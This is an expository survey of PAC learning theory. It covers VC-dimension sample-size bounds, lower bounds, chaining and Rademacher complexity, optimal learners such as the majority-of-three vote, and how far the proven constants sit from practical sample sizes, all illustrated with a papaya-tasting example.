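For lines with ε = δ = 0.05, the condition is n ≥ 40 · log₂(40 · Π(2n)). Solving this by iteration gives about 1,500 examples, compared with 128,000 from the 1971 inequality. Both numbers guarantee that a line with no training errors has a true error of at most 5%, but 128,000 examples also guarantee that every other line's training error is within 5 percentage points of its true error.

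Blumer and colleagues also take n out of the logarithm. They show that

n ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

is enough, which gives 3,851 examples for lines. In *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1993) improved on earlier bounds of this kind by a factor of about 4 log₂ e, or 5.8.

The VC dimension can help even when the class is finite. Suppose we describe each papaya by the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and use half-spaces as rules. Only finitely many of these rules are distinct on such inputs, so the union bound over rules applies. But there are at least 2^499,500 distinct rules, so the finite-class bound requires at least 6.9 million examples for ε = δ = 0.05. The VC dimension is only 1,001, so the bound with Π(2n) requires about 451,000 examples.

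### A few mistakes

A single mislabelled papaya can mean that every line makes at least one training error, and the bound for the realizable setting then gives no guarantee. But that one label probably doesn't raise the number of examples needed from 1,500 to 128,000.

The swapping argument behind the 1971 inequality allows for all n pairs contributing +1 or −1 to the difference in mistake counts between the two samples. If a rule makes only K mistakes on the 2n examples, at most K pairs contribute. Hoeffding's inequality for K terms then bounds the chance that the difference in error rates, L̂′ − L̂, is at least t by exp(−n²t²/(2K)), which is much smaller than exp(−nt²/2) when K is much smaller than n.

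Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this in 1974 to bound the gap relative to the square root of the true error. Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, give the result with constants that Anthony and Shawe-Taylor obtained in 1993:

P( some rule has L(h) − L̂(h) > η√L(h) ) ≤ 4Π(2n) exp(−nη²/4).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and write A for the resulting η², so that A = 4(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ))/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies L − L̂ ≤ √(AL). This is a quadratic inequality in √L, and solving it gives

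L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + A/2 + √(A·L̂(h) + A²/4) ≤ L̂(h) + A + √(A·L̂(h)).

If the training error is zero, only A remains, and it shrinks like (ln n)/n. If the training error is large, the square-root term dominates and the bound shrinks at the slower rate. The table gives the upper limit on the true error of every line in the plane, for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Training error | Limit from the 1971 inequality | Limit from the relative inequality |
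|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.1% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 46.1% | 36.9% |

The relative inequality is better in every row. It only covers rules that look better than they are, but this is the dangerous direction.

A learner can also accept a rule if its training error is at most half the target error ε. If L(h) > ε and L̂(h) ≤ ε/2, the gap is more than √(εL(h))/2, so we can set η = √ε/2, which gives the exponent −nε/16. For lines, about 10,400 examples are enough to be 95% sure that every line with a training error of at most 2.5% has a true error of at most 5%. The 1971 inequality would require the 569,000 examples needed to guarantee that no gap exceeds 2.5 points.

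For ERM, Bartlett and Lugosi combine a relative bound for all rules with an inequality of Bernstein's type for the best rule h*. The sample size for a true error within ε of the best is then of order

(L(h*)/ε² + 1/ε) · (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

The two terms in the first bracket are equal when L(h*) = ε. If the best rule's error is at most ε, the accuracy we want, learning takes about as many examples as if the best rule made no errors.

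### What no learner can avoid

Every sample size so far has been an upper bound on how many examples are needed, and most of these bounds were for ERM. A better learner might need far fewer. Ruling this out requires an argument that covers every possible learner.

Suppose the class shatters some set of 2n kinds of papaya. All 2n kinds are equally common, and a fair coin toss for each kind determines whether it is tasty. Because the class shatters the set, some rule in the class gives exactly these labels, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees n examples.

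As with the student ID numbers, the sample covers at most half of the kinds and gives no information about the labels of the others, so the expected true error, averaged over the coin tosses and the samples, is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must then have an expected error of at least 1/4, so each learner fails on some fixed distribution with fixed labels. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time, tosses its own coins and chooses a rule from outside the class. Because random samples contain repeats, a sample of n misses about 61% of the kinds when n is large, and the expected error is about 0.30.

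Since the error never exceeds 1, an average error of 1/4 means the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise the average would be below 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. More generally, Blumer and colleagues show that with d shattered points and n examples, the expected error is at least (d − n)/(2d) for some labelling. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the version with 2n points.

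"No free lunch" is the usual name for results of this kind. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce them to counting. In their example with arithmetic modulo 19, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and 19¹⁵ of these give each possible value at 0. They add that experience with earlier problems can't solve this by itself, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is another learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

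### Rare papayas and biased coins

The argument with 2n points shows that the sample size must grow with d, but not how it depends on ε. Two further constructions give the right dependence for small ε.

The first construction makes informative examples rare. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, take d shattered points, put probability 1 − 8ε on one of them and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Nearly every example is then a copy of the common point and gives no information about the labels of the rest. With n = (d − 1)/(32ε), the expected number of draws from the rare points is only (d − 1)/4, and with a large enough probability the learner sees at most half of them. It must guess the labels of the others, so its expected error is at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues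 conclude that for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100 every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, even in the realizable setting. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, replace 32 with 12 for δ below 1/20.

Two points are enough to show how the minimum depends on δ. Suppose point b has very slightly more than 5% of the probability and point a has the rest, and that two rules in the class agree on a but not on b. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1%, a sample of 58 examples contains only copies of a more than 5% of the time. Any fixed answer for b is then wrong for one of the two rules. So for lines with ε = δ = 0.05, a deterministic learner needs at least 59 examples, while the upper limit is about 1,500. For the half-spaces on 1,000 questions, Devroye and Lugosi's bound gives a minimum of about 1,667, while the upper limit is 451,000. In theory the two limits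 differ only by a factor of order log(1/ε), which is about 3 here, so most of the practical difference comes from the constants.

In the agnostic setting, the second construction makes the labels noisy. Suppose each of d shattered kinds of papaya is tasty either 55% or 45% of the time, and the learner has to find out which. If all papayas of a kind tasted the same, one bite would be enough to tell whether that kind was tasty. With noise, the learner needs roughly 270 bites of each kind to be right about that kind 95% of the time. If the probabilities are 1/2 ± c, it needs on the order of 1/c² bites per kind. A wrong choice raises the error on that kind by 2c, so c has to be of order ε to make the problem hard, and the total number of examples is of order d/ε².

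Devroye and Lugosi combine the noisy points with a common, easy one, which lets them set the best error in the class to any value L between 0 and 1/2. They show that, for large n, every learner has an expected excess error of at least order √(L(d − 1)/n) on some distribution. Reducing this to ε requires n to be at least of order Ld/ε². Apart from the logarithm, this depends on L in the same way as Bartlett and Lugosi's upper bound.

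The factor 1/ε² could come from noise or from the lack of a perfect rule in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case without noise, where each input has one correct label but the class may contain no rule that gets them all right. How the sample size grows then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is infinite, as it is for lines in the plane, the sample size still grows like 1/ε². If K is finite, it grows like 1/ε. For a fixed δ, K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do better.

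Their lower bound holds even without label noise. They spread a small probability over a large number of inputs and fix each input's label with one toss of a slightly biased coin. A learner can memorise the labels it sees, but it never sees most of the inputs, so finding out which way the coin is biased is about as hard as with noisy labels.

Ben-David and colleagues give d/ε² as the standard upper bound for ERM in the fully agnostic setting, without the factor log(1/ε), which chaining removes.

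### Learnable or not

For binary labels, the upper and lower bounds now fit together. If we leave aside the classes with measurability problems, the following statements are equivalent:

- The class has finite VC dimension.
- It has the uniform convergence property.
- ERM learns it in the agnostic setting, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the distribution.
- Some learner succeeds in the realizable setting, again with a sample size that doesn't depend on the distribution.

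The first statement implies the second by the 1971 inequality and Sauer's lemma. The second implies the third by the four-line argument for ERM, and the third implies the fourth because the realizable setting is a special case. The fourth implies the first because no sample size is enough if d is infinite. For every n, the class then shatters some set of 2n points, and every learner fails on some labelling of it. Blumer and colleagues proved the equivalence of the first and last statements in 1989.

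If a learner achieves moderate accuracy and confidence with a fixed number of examples on every realizable problem for a class, then the class can be learned to any accuracy. Suppose a learner, given n = 500 examples, keeps its error below 1/8 with probability above 6/7 on every such problem. The class then shatters no set of 1,000 points, so d is at most 999. ERM can therefore reach any accuracy and any confidence given enough examples, even with noisy labels.

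### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem requires one sample size that works for every rule in the class. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so it isn't learnable in this sense. But unions of at most s intervals have VC dimension 2s, and Blumer and colleagues describe a practical learner whose sample size grows with s. Convex polygons can also be learned if the sample size may depend on the number of corners.

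The theorem doesn't account for computing time. For half-spaces in the realizable setting, linear programming finds a rule with no training errors in polynomial time. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give an example where finding such a rule is hard. In their example, a rule accepts a papaya if it passes at least one of k tests, each of which requires several yes-or-no features to have particular values. With m features and fixed k, the VC dimension is of order m, so a number of examples of order m is enough for fixed ε and δ. But finding a rule of this form that fits the sample can be NP-hard, and exhaustive search takes more than polynomial time. Extra data can make up for the lack of computing time. The best efficient learner they knew of searches a larger class, in which fitting the sample is easy, but it needs a number of examples of order mᵏ. For m = 100 and k = 3, mᵏ is 10,000 times as large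 as m.

The lower bounds also apply to the worst distribution, which, as Devroye and Lugosi stress, changes with n. On any one distribution, the learner's error may fall much faster than the bound. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, credits Benedek and Itai with a separate criterion for learning under a single known distribution. A class meets it if, for every ε, there is a finite list of rules such that every rule in the class is within ε of one on the list. The distance between two rules here is the probability that they disagree.

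The class of all rules that answer "tasty" on only finitely many inputs shows how different this criterion is. If colour and softness vary continuously, any two of these rules agree with probability 1, so a list with one rule is enough. All the rules have the same true error, so ERM can't choose badly, yet uniform convergence fails for this class, as we saw earlier.

With infinitely many possible labels, learning can succeed without uniform convergence even when the learner knows nothing about the distribution. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of papaya, and each rule has a finite list of kinds. If a papaya's kind is on the list, its label is the whole list, and otherwise its label is "no". Assume one of these rules gives the correct labels. If the sample contains a label other than "no", the learner can read the whole rule from it. If not, a sensible learner answers "no" every time,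 and its error is the probability that a papaya's kind is on the list. If that probability exceeds ε, the chance that n examples all miss the list is at most exp(−nε). For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 examples are enough, however long the list is.

Uniform convergence fails for the same class. Suppose a million kinds of papaya are equally common and the correct label is always "no". After 60 examples, the rule whose list contains all the unseen kinds has no training errors, but it is wrong on more than 99.99% of new papayas. ERM can return this rule because it may return any rule with the lowest training error. A version of ERM that prefers the shortest list would succeed, so the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties. The lower bound for binary labels doesn't apply because it requires that the seen labels give no information about the unseen ones, and in this class a single label can determine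 all the others.

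## Can the bounds be sharpened, and does the best learner need them?

In the agnostic setting, the upper bound on the sample size is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², but the lower bound has no log(1/ε). The logarithm comes from the union bound over patterns of mistakes, which adds the term d ln(2en/d). This term is of order d ln(1/ε) when n is of order d/ε².

Most of these patterns are nearly identical. On 10,000 papayas, moving the softness threshold past one fruit changes the training error by 0.01 percentage points. If one threshold has a small gap, its neighbour almost certainly has one too, but the union bound adds a failure probability for each.

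### Matching random signs

To count neighbours more cheaply, we first need a measure of the class that doesn't start from a list of patterns. Give the i-th papaya in the sample a sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let vᵢ be 1 if a rule mislabels that papaya and 0 otherwise. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is

Rad = the expectation of the largest value, over all rules in the class, of (σ₁v₁ + … + σₙvₙ)/n.

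Rad is zero for a single rule, because the signs cancel on average. If the class can produce every pattern of mistakes, then for any assignment of signs some rule errs on exactly the papayas with a plus sign, and Rad is 1/2.

The signs correspond to the coin tosses in the ghost sample argument. With Jensen's inequality, the expectation of the largest L − L̂ is therefore at most the expectation of the largest signed sum over both samples, and this is at most 2·E[Rad]. Replacing one papaya changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities of this kind, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

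L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2·E[Rad] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is the allowance for one fixed rule, so the whole cost of having a class to choose from is in Rad.

For a finite list of patterns, Massart's lemma bounds Rad. Suppose there are N patterns with at most m mistakes each, and let Z be the largest signed sum. For any λ > 0, exp(λZ) is at most the sum of the N individual exponentials, each of which has expectation at most exp(λ²m/2). Jensen's inequality then gives E[Z] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λm/2, and the best λ makes this √(2m ln N). The bound still grows with N, but it is smaller when the patterns have few mistakes, and chaining uses this.

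### Chaining on 1,023 papayas

If 1,023 papayas are lined up by softness and none is tasty, a threshold that accepts the first k makes mistakes on exactly those k. Since k runs from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible patterns of mistakes. The signed sum for k is the position of a random walk after k steps, and the expected maximum of that walk is about 25. Massart's lemma, applied to all 1,024 patterns, gives an upper bound of 119.

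The number k can be written with ten binary digits. The first digit determines whether the first 512 fruits are in the pattern, the second whether the next 256 are, and so on down to a single fruit. Every pattern is therefore a sum of at most ten blocks, so the largest signed sum is at most the total of the largest contributions from the ten steps, one for each digit. At step j, a block contains 1,024/2ʲ fruits and can go in 2^(j−1) places or be left out. Massart's lemma gives 26.6 for the first step, 23.7 for the second, 20.3 for the third and 3.5 for the last, and the total over all ten steps is 134.

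That is worse than the direct bound of 119. Chaining gives the better bound only for larger samples, because the direct bound is √(2 ln(n + 1)) times √n, while the chained one is about 4.5 times √n for every n. The factor of 4.5 doesn't grow because the blocks halve in length at each step, while their increasing number affects the bound only through the square root of its logarithm, so the contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With 1,048,575 papayas, the direct bound is about 5,390 and the chained bound about 4,600, while the true value is about 820.

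Other classes have no binary digits to use, so we use a cover instead. A set of patterns is a cover at distance r if every pattern the class can produce differs from some pattern in the set on at most a fraction r of the sample. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For thresholds and r = 1%, 50 evenly spaced patterns are enough, whether the sample has 1,000 papayas or a million.

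Haussler proved in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d has a cover of at most (C/r)ᵈ patterns, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) gives the bound with C = 4e², about 30, and includes a short proof of a weaker version. For that proof, suppose we have M rules, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction r of the inputs. If we draw m = 2 ln M/r inputs at random, the chance that two given rules agree on all of them is at most exp(−rm) = 1/M². There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so for some draw of m inputs, every two rules disagree on at least one input. By Sauer's lemma, M is then at most (em/d)ᵈ, and since m grows only like ln M, this limits M. A largest possible set of such rules is also a cover, because any rule far from all of them could be added to the set. The resulting bound has an extra factor of log(1/r) inside the bracket,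 as did an earlier bound of Dudley's. Haussler's own proof is harder, but *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) derives his bound in a few lines from the performance of the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a learner described below.

Chaining now works as it did for thresholds. At step j, approximate each pattern by a member of a cover at distance 2⁻ʲ.

1. Two successive approximations of the same pattern differ on at most a fraction 3·2⁻ʲ of the sample.
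2. The logarithm of the number of possible differences is at most 2d ln(C·2ʲ), since each difference involves one member of each of two covers.
3. By Massart's lemma, step j adds at most √(12·2⁻ʲ·d ln(C·2ʲ)/n) to Rad.
4. The sum over all steps is a constant times √(d/n).

The gap is then at most of order √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n), and the sample size is of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

This matches the lower bound, so ERM is an optimal agnostic learner, up to a constant, in the worst case over all distributions. Alon and colleagues credit the result to Dudley's chaining, Haussler's cover and Talagrand's work on empirical processes. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of Dudley's bound that follows the same steps, halving the radius each time.

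Removing the logarithm doesn't reduce the number of examples required in practice. Dudley's bound writes the sum over steps as an integral, which is multiplied by 10/√n in the version that Alon and colleagues quote. With C = 4e², this bound requires about 800,000 examples before the expected largest gap for lines in the plane falls to 5 percentage points. The ghost sample argument with Jensen's inequality, logarithm included, guarantees the same gap with 95% probability from 27,700 examples. Comparing the leading terms, chaining with these constants would give the smaller bound only once ln(2en/d) exceeded about 330.

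### Functions with more than two values

Suppose rules predict a score between −1 and 1 instead of a label, and we want the average score on the sample to be close to the expected score for every rule in the class. The fat-shattering dimension then replaces the VC dimension. At a scale γ, it is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that, however we then mark the inputs "high" or "low", some rule in the class scores at least γ/2 above the threshold at every high input and at least γ/2 below it at every low one.

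If we know only that this dimension is finite at scale γ, we generally can't estimate the averages to within less than γ. One example is the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ. No two of these functions differ by γ or more at any input, so the dimension at scale γ is zero. Yet for any sample, the class contains a function that is almost 0 at every sampled input and almost γ everywhere else, so its sample average is almost γ below its expectation.

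The best achievable error is therefore γ + ε. Earlier results either achieved this error with extra logarithms in the sample size, or had the right sample size but an error of Cγ + ε for some constant C above 1. More data can't reduce the Cγ term. In October 2026, Alon and colleagues proved that (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant, are enough for an error of γ + ε, where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. They also showed that some classes need that many.

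Their covers exist only at distances above α = γ/2, so the approximations can't become arbitrarily fine. In ordinary chaining, two successive approximations are each about α from the function, so they may be 2α apart however many steps we take. Dudley's bound then contains a term 4α, which symmetrisation doubles to 8α = 4γ. Alon and colleagues choose the covers jointly, so that successive approximations move closer together even though neither gets closer than α to the function. This reduces the term from 4α to α, so for γ = 0.1 the error that no amount of data removes falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

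### Where ERM falls short

In the realizable setting, the bound for ERM is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Chaining can't remove the log(1/ε) factor here, because some versions of ERM need that many examples.

Suppose 1,000 kinds of papaya are equally common, none of them is tasty, and the class contains the rules that accept at most one kind, so d = 1. After 6,000 papayas, about 2.5 kinds on average are missing from the sample, and the chance that at least one is missing is about 92%. A version of ERM that accepts the lowest-numbered missing kind makes no training errors but is wrong on 0.1% of new papayas. It stops making this mistake only when it has seen every kind, which takes roughly N ln N draws for N kinds (the coupon collector's problem). Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) describe the general construction in *Majority-of-Three*, where the rules accept at most d inputs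 out of roughly n/log(n/d).

The number of kinds in these constructions grows with n, but the logarithm can remain even when the distribution is fixed, as Hanneke and Xu (2025) report in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*. For rules that accept a single whole number, the worst version of ERM has error that falls like (log n)/n on some fixed distribution, while for thresholds on the whole numbers it falls like 1/n.

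A better tie-break would solve the papaya problem, since "no papaya is tasty" is in the class. For other classes no tie-break helps. Suppose every rule in the class must accept exactly one of 1,001 kinds of papaya, and the tasty kind is the one the market doesn't sell. After 6,000 papayas, the sample shows only that the tasty kind is among the three or four that haven't appeared. A learner that must return a rule from the class has to pick one of these, and it picks wrongly more than 60% of the time. A learner that may answer "nothing is tasty" makes no mistakes, because the tasty kind is never sold. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) calls this kind of structure a hollow star and shows that every proper learner, meaning one that returns a rule from the class, does worse in such classes.

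### Three votes

The majority vote of several rules need not belong to the class. A learner can split the sample into three equal parts, train the same version of ERM on each part, and give a new input the label that at least two of the three rules assign.

In the first papaya problem, each of the three rules is trained on only 2,000 papayas, which leave out about 135 kinds. Each rule accepts one of the kinds missing from its sample. The vote is wrong only if two rules accept the same kind, which happens about 20% of the time, even though low-numbered kinds are more likely to be accepted. A single rule trained on all 6,000 papayas is wrong 92% of the time. The vote does better because its three rules rarely make the same mistake, although each is worse than the single rule.

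Voting wouldn't help if all three rules tended to fail on the same inputs. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that such inputs can't be common:

1. Let p(x) be the probability that a rule trained on a random third of the data is wrong on input x. The expected error of one rule is the average of p(x). The probability that two independently trained rules are both wrong is the average of p(x)².
2. Group the inputs by difficulty, so that p(x) is between 1/2 and 1 in the first group, between 1/4 and 1/2 in the second, and about 2⁻ⁱ in the i-th.
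3. The i-th group has probability at most of order i·2ⁱ·d/n. If it were more common, enough training examples would fall into it for the uniform bound on rules without training errors to force p(x) lower.
4. To bound the error of a single rule, multiply the probability of each group by 2⁻ⁱ. The contributions don't shrink from one group to the next, which leaves room for a logarithm. For two rules that are both wrong, multiply by 4⁻ⁱ instead. The contributions are then of order i·2⁻ⁱ·d/n, and their sum is of order d/n.

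Overlap between the parts of the sample can increase the error. Hans Simon's 2015 version trained the first rule on one third of the sample, the second on two thirds and the last on all of it. This gives two of the rules more data, but it can also make them err on the same points. Aden-Ali and colleagues construct a class on which the error of Simon's version has an extra factor of log log(n/d).

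Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, was the first to reach the optimal order, (d + log(1/δ))/ε, with high probability and for every class. His learner takes a vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data, which are chosen recursively. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, counts about n^0.79 voters in Hanneke's learner for n examples, or nearly 1,500 for 10,000 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a heuristic Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, also reaches this order. Bagging trains each voter on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the sample. By Høgsgaard's count, Larsen's proof requires 18 ln(2n/δ) voters, or about 232 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

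Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the vote of three achieves the optimal order for the expected error, and conjectured that it also does so for the guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026, in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n. In the proof, they draw q new inputs and bound the probability that two of the rules are both wrong on all q of them, which controls how often the overlap between the rules' mistakes is unusually large. They had a longer proof first, and found this one by running GPT-5.5 Pro repeatedly on an outline of it.

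Hanneke's proof and the proofs for the vote of three still use uniform convergence, but only as an intermediate step. They apply the bound for rules with no training errors to each voter, often within a small region of the input space, and then use the independence of the samples. Larsen's proof has Hanneke's analysis at its core. None of these proofs shows that the final vote belongs to a class with small gaps.

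### Leaving one papaya out

An older approach works out the chance of a wrong prediction without comparing training error with true error. Suppose we have n + 1 papayas and know how all but one of them taste. Since the papayas are independent draws from the same distribution, the unknown one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The chance that the learner predicts its taste wrongly is therefore the expected fraction of papayas the learner would get wrong if we hid each one in turn.

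The one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth keeps this fraction small. It lists all the labellings of the n + 1 papayas that the class can produce, and connects two labellings if they differ on exactly one papaya. With one label hidden, at most two labellings remain possible, and if there are two, they are connected. The learner chooses a direction for every connection in advance and predicts the labelling that the connection points to. The number of mistakes is the number of connections that point away from the true labelling.

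For thresholds, the labellings form a single chain from "accept none" to "accept all". If every connection points towards the labelling that accepts more fruit, each labelling has at most one connection pointing away from it, so the learner is wrong on at most one of the n + 1 hidden papayas. For a general class, the graph and all its parts have at most d times as many connections as labellings, so we can direct the connections such that at most d point away from any labelling. The expected error is therefore at most d/(n + 1).

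This bound has no hidden constant. For lines in the plane, 59 papayas are enough for an expected error of at most 5%. By Markov's inequality, 1,199 are enough for an error of at most 5% with probability 95%, fewer than the 1,500 or so that the uniform bound requires for ERM. But the sample size required by the Markov argument grows like 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), and Aden-Ali and colleagues recount an earlier result that some versions of the algorithm do no better. A vote among one-inclusion predictors trained on longer and longer initial stretches of the sample brings the growth back to log(1/δ), and the proof does not need uniform convergence.

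*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) instead bounds how much a learner's mistakes reveal about which examples it trained on, and recovers the optimal realizable guarantee for a randomised majority of five.

### Between perfect and noisy

L* is the lowest true error in the class. ERM's excess error can exceed the best achievable by a logarithmic factor when L* = 0, but by no more than a constant factor when L* is, say, 30%. For values in between, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) found in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that the excess error of ERM, like that of every other proper learner, can be too large by a factor of order √ln(1/L*). Ignoring constants, the factor is only about 1.5 for L* = 10%, 2.1 for 1% and 3 for 0.01%. Their own learner avoids this factor, but its error bound has a factor of log⁵(n/d) in another term.

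Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor in August 2026. For every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, their classifier f satisfies

L(f) ≤ L* + 2·10⁸ · ( √(L*(d + ln(48/δ))/n) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n ).

When L* is zero, only the second term remains, and the error is of order d/n, which is optimal in the realizable case. When L* is large, the square root dominates and gives the agnostic order √(d/n). The learner doesn't require L* or δ as input, and no learner can improve anything but the constant in the formula, whatever the value of L*.

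The proof starts from the one-inclusion graph, which now has to contain all 2ⁿ labellings of n papayas because the class may have no rule that fits the labels. To choose the directions of the edges, Mathiasen and colleagues imagine hiding each papaya with probability 1/2, fitting the best rule to the visible ones and using it to predict the hidden ones. The number of hidden mistakes minus the number of visible ones is a sum with random signs, so a Rademacher complexity bounds it, and chaining bounds that complexity. The proof uses the VC dimension d only here. If the best rule makes k mistakes on the sample, the leave-one-out predictor makes at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d.

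The learner then averages the predictors trained on successive initial stretches of the first two thirds of the data, which makes the guarantee hold with high probability. The average is a score between −1 and 1, which the learner must convert to a label. A majority vote could double the error. This is harmless when L* is zero, but otherwise it could turn the leading L* in the bound into 2L*. The learner instead uses the last third of the data to choose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. This step is ordinary ERM, with a uniform bound over the simple class of thresholds. The proof is therefore mainly a leave-one-out argument that uses chaining, with uniform convergence needed at the end for the choice of threshold.

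The optimal order describes how the required sample size grows, but the constant can still make the calculated size useless in practice. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most 5% with 95% probability when some line in the plane classifies without error.

| Learner | Order of the sample size | Examples for lines |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, with the growth function | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | about 1,500 |
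| One-inclusion graph, with Markov's inequality | d/(εδ) | 1,199 |
| Vote of three, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 1.2 billion |
| Mathiasen and colleagues, with L* = 0 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 39 billion |

The proven bounds for the two learners with the optimal order require by far the most examples. If the best line has an error of 10%, the formula of Mathiasen and colleagues requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ examples to guarantee an error at most 5 percentage points higher, while the 1971 inequality requires about 569,000 to guarantee the same for ERM. For lines, the proven bound for the vote of three falls below a standard bound for ERM only when the number of examples, n, has about three million digits.

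The constants are large because the proofs lose a factor at almost every step. They aren't evidence that the learners need billions of examples. In the problem with 1,000 kinds of papaya, the vote of three was already better than ERM with 6,000 examples.

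## When do the bounds give a usable number?

The constants in the 1971 inequality are tiny compared with those proved for the optimal learners, but they still make it expensive. The sample it requires is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, so we can state the price per unit of dimension. Let r = n/d be the number of examples per dimension. With the simpler form of Sauer's lemma, and without the term ln(4/δ), the bound on the gap is

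√( 8 ln(2e·r) / r ),

which depends only on r. (For ε = δ = 0.05, the omitted term adds about 14,000 examples in total, whatever d is.)

No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until there are r = 44 examples per dimension. It falls to 1/2 at r = 228, and only above that can it show that a rule with a perfect training score is better than tossing a coin. The table compares it with two of the sharper bounds from earlier sections.

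| Allowed difference between training and true error | 1971 inequality | With Jensen's inequality | Only rules with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 44 per dimension | 8 | 13 |
| 50 points | 228 | 44 | 30 |
| 10 points | 8,600 | 1,840 | 202 |
| 5 points | 39,300 | 8,600 | 450 |

The 1971 inequality is therefore usable when d is small and examples are plentiful. For a line in the plane, a million papayas guarantee a gap of at most about 2 percentage points. For half-spaces on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, where d = 1,001, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points takes about 39 million examples.

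Lecturers often recommend far fewer examples than the theory requires. Abu-Mostafa teaches the rule of thumb n ≥ 10d. Lin writes in *The VC Dimension* that theory requires about 10,000 examples per dimension, but that ten are "often enough" in practice. The 10,000 figure comes from the case d = 3 and ε = δ = 0.1, for which Lin's form of the inequality requires 29,300 examples.

The rule of ten examples per dimension doesn't follow from the inequality. Abu-Mostafa plots nᵈe⁻ⁿ to show how n grows with d, but replacing the exponent −nε²/8 with −n sets ε = √8, a gap of 283 percentage points. With ten examples per dimension, the actual inequality only bounds the gap by 179 points. The rule has some theoretical support in the realizable setting, where the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1), which is just under 10% when n = 10d.

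Both numbers can be far from the sample size needed when the problem is noisy. Suppose the class shatters d equally common kinds of papaya, and each fruit has a 50% chance of being tasty, whatever its kind. The learner tastes about ten of each kind and predicts the majority result for that kind. This rule gets about 38% of the sample wrong, although every rule has a true error of 50%, so the gap is 12 points. Reducing the gap to 5 points takes about 64 fruits of each kind. Ten examples per dimension is therefore too few for this problem, and 39,300 is about 600 times the number needed.

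### 738 papayas for every threshold

The class of rays, "tasty if the softness is at most t", shows that much of the excess comes from the proof. Suppose first that no papaya is tasty. A ray's mistakes are then exactly the papayas it labels tasty, which is the setting of the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the probability of a gap above ε in one direction is at most C·exp(−2nε²), but they did not give a value for C. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured two years later that C = 1 is enough. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved this whenever exp(−2nε²) is at most 1/2, and concluded that for both directions together

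P( some threshold has a gap above ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

holds for every ε. The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed rule. For ε = δ = 0.05, 738 papayas are therefore enough for all thresholds, while the 1971 inequality, even with the exact growth function Π(2n) = 2n + 1, requires about 51,000.

Massart also showed that the constants can't be improved. If softness varies continuously, the real probability that some threshold strays by 5 points on 738 papayas is just under 5%. For a single threshold in the middle of the range, it is about 0.7%. Covering all thresholds therefore raises the probability, but not above the 5% bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one threshold.

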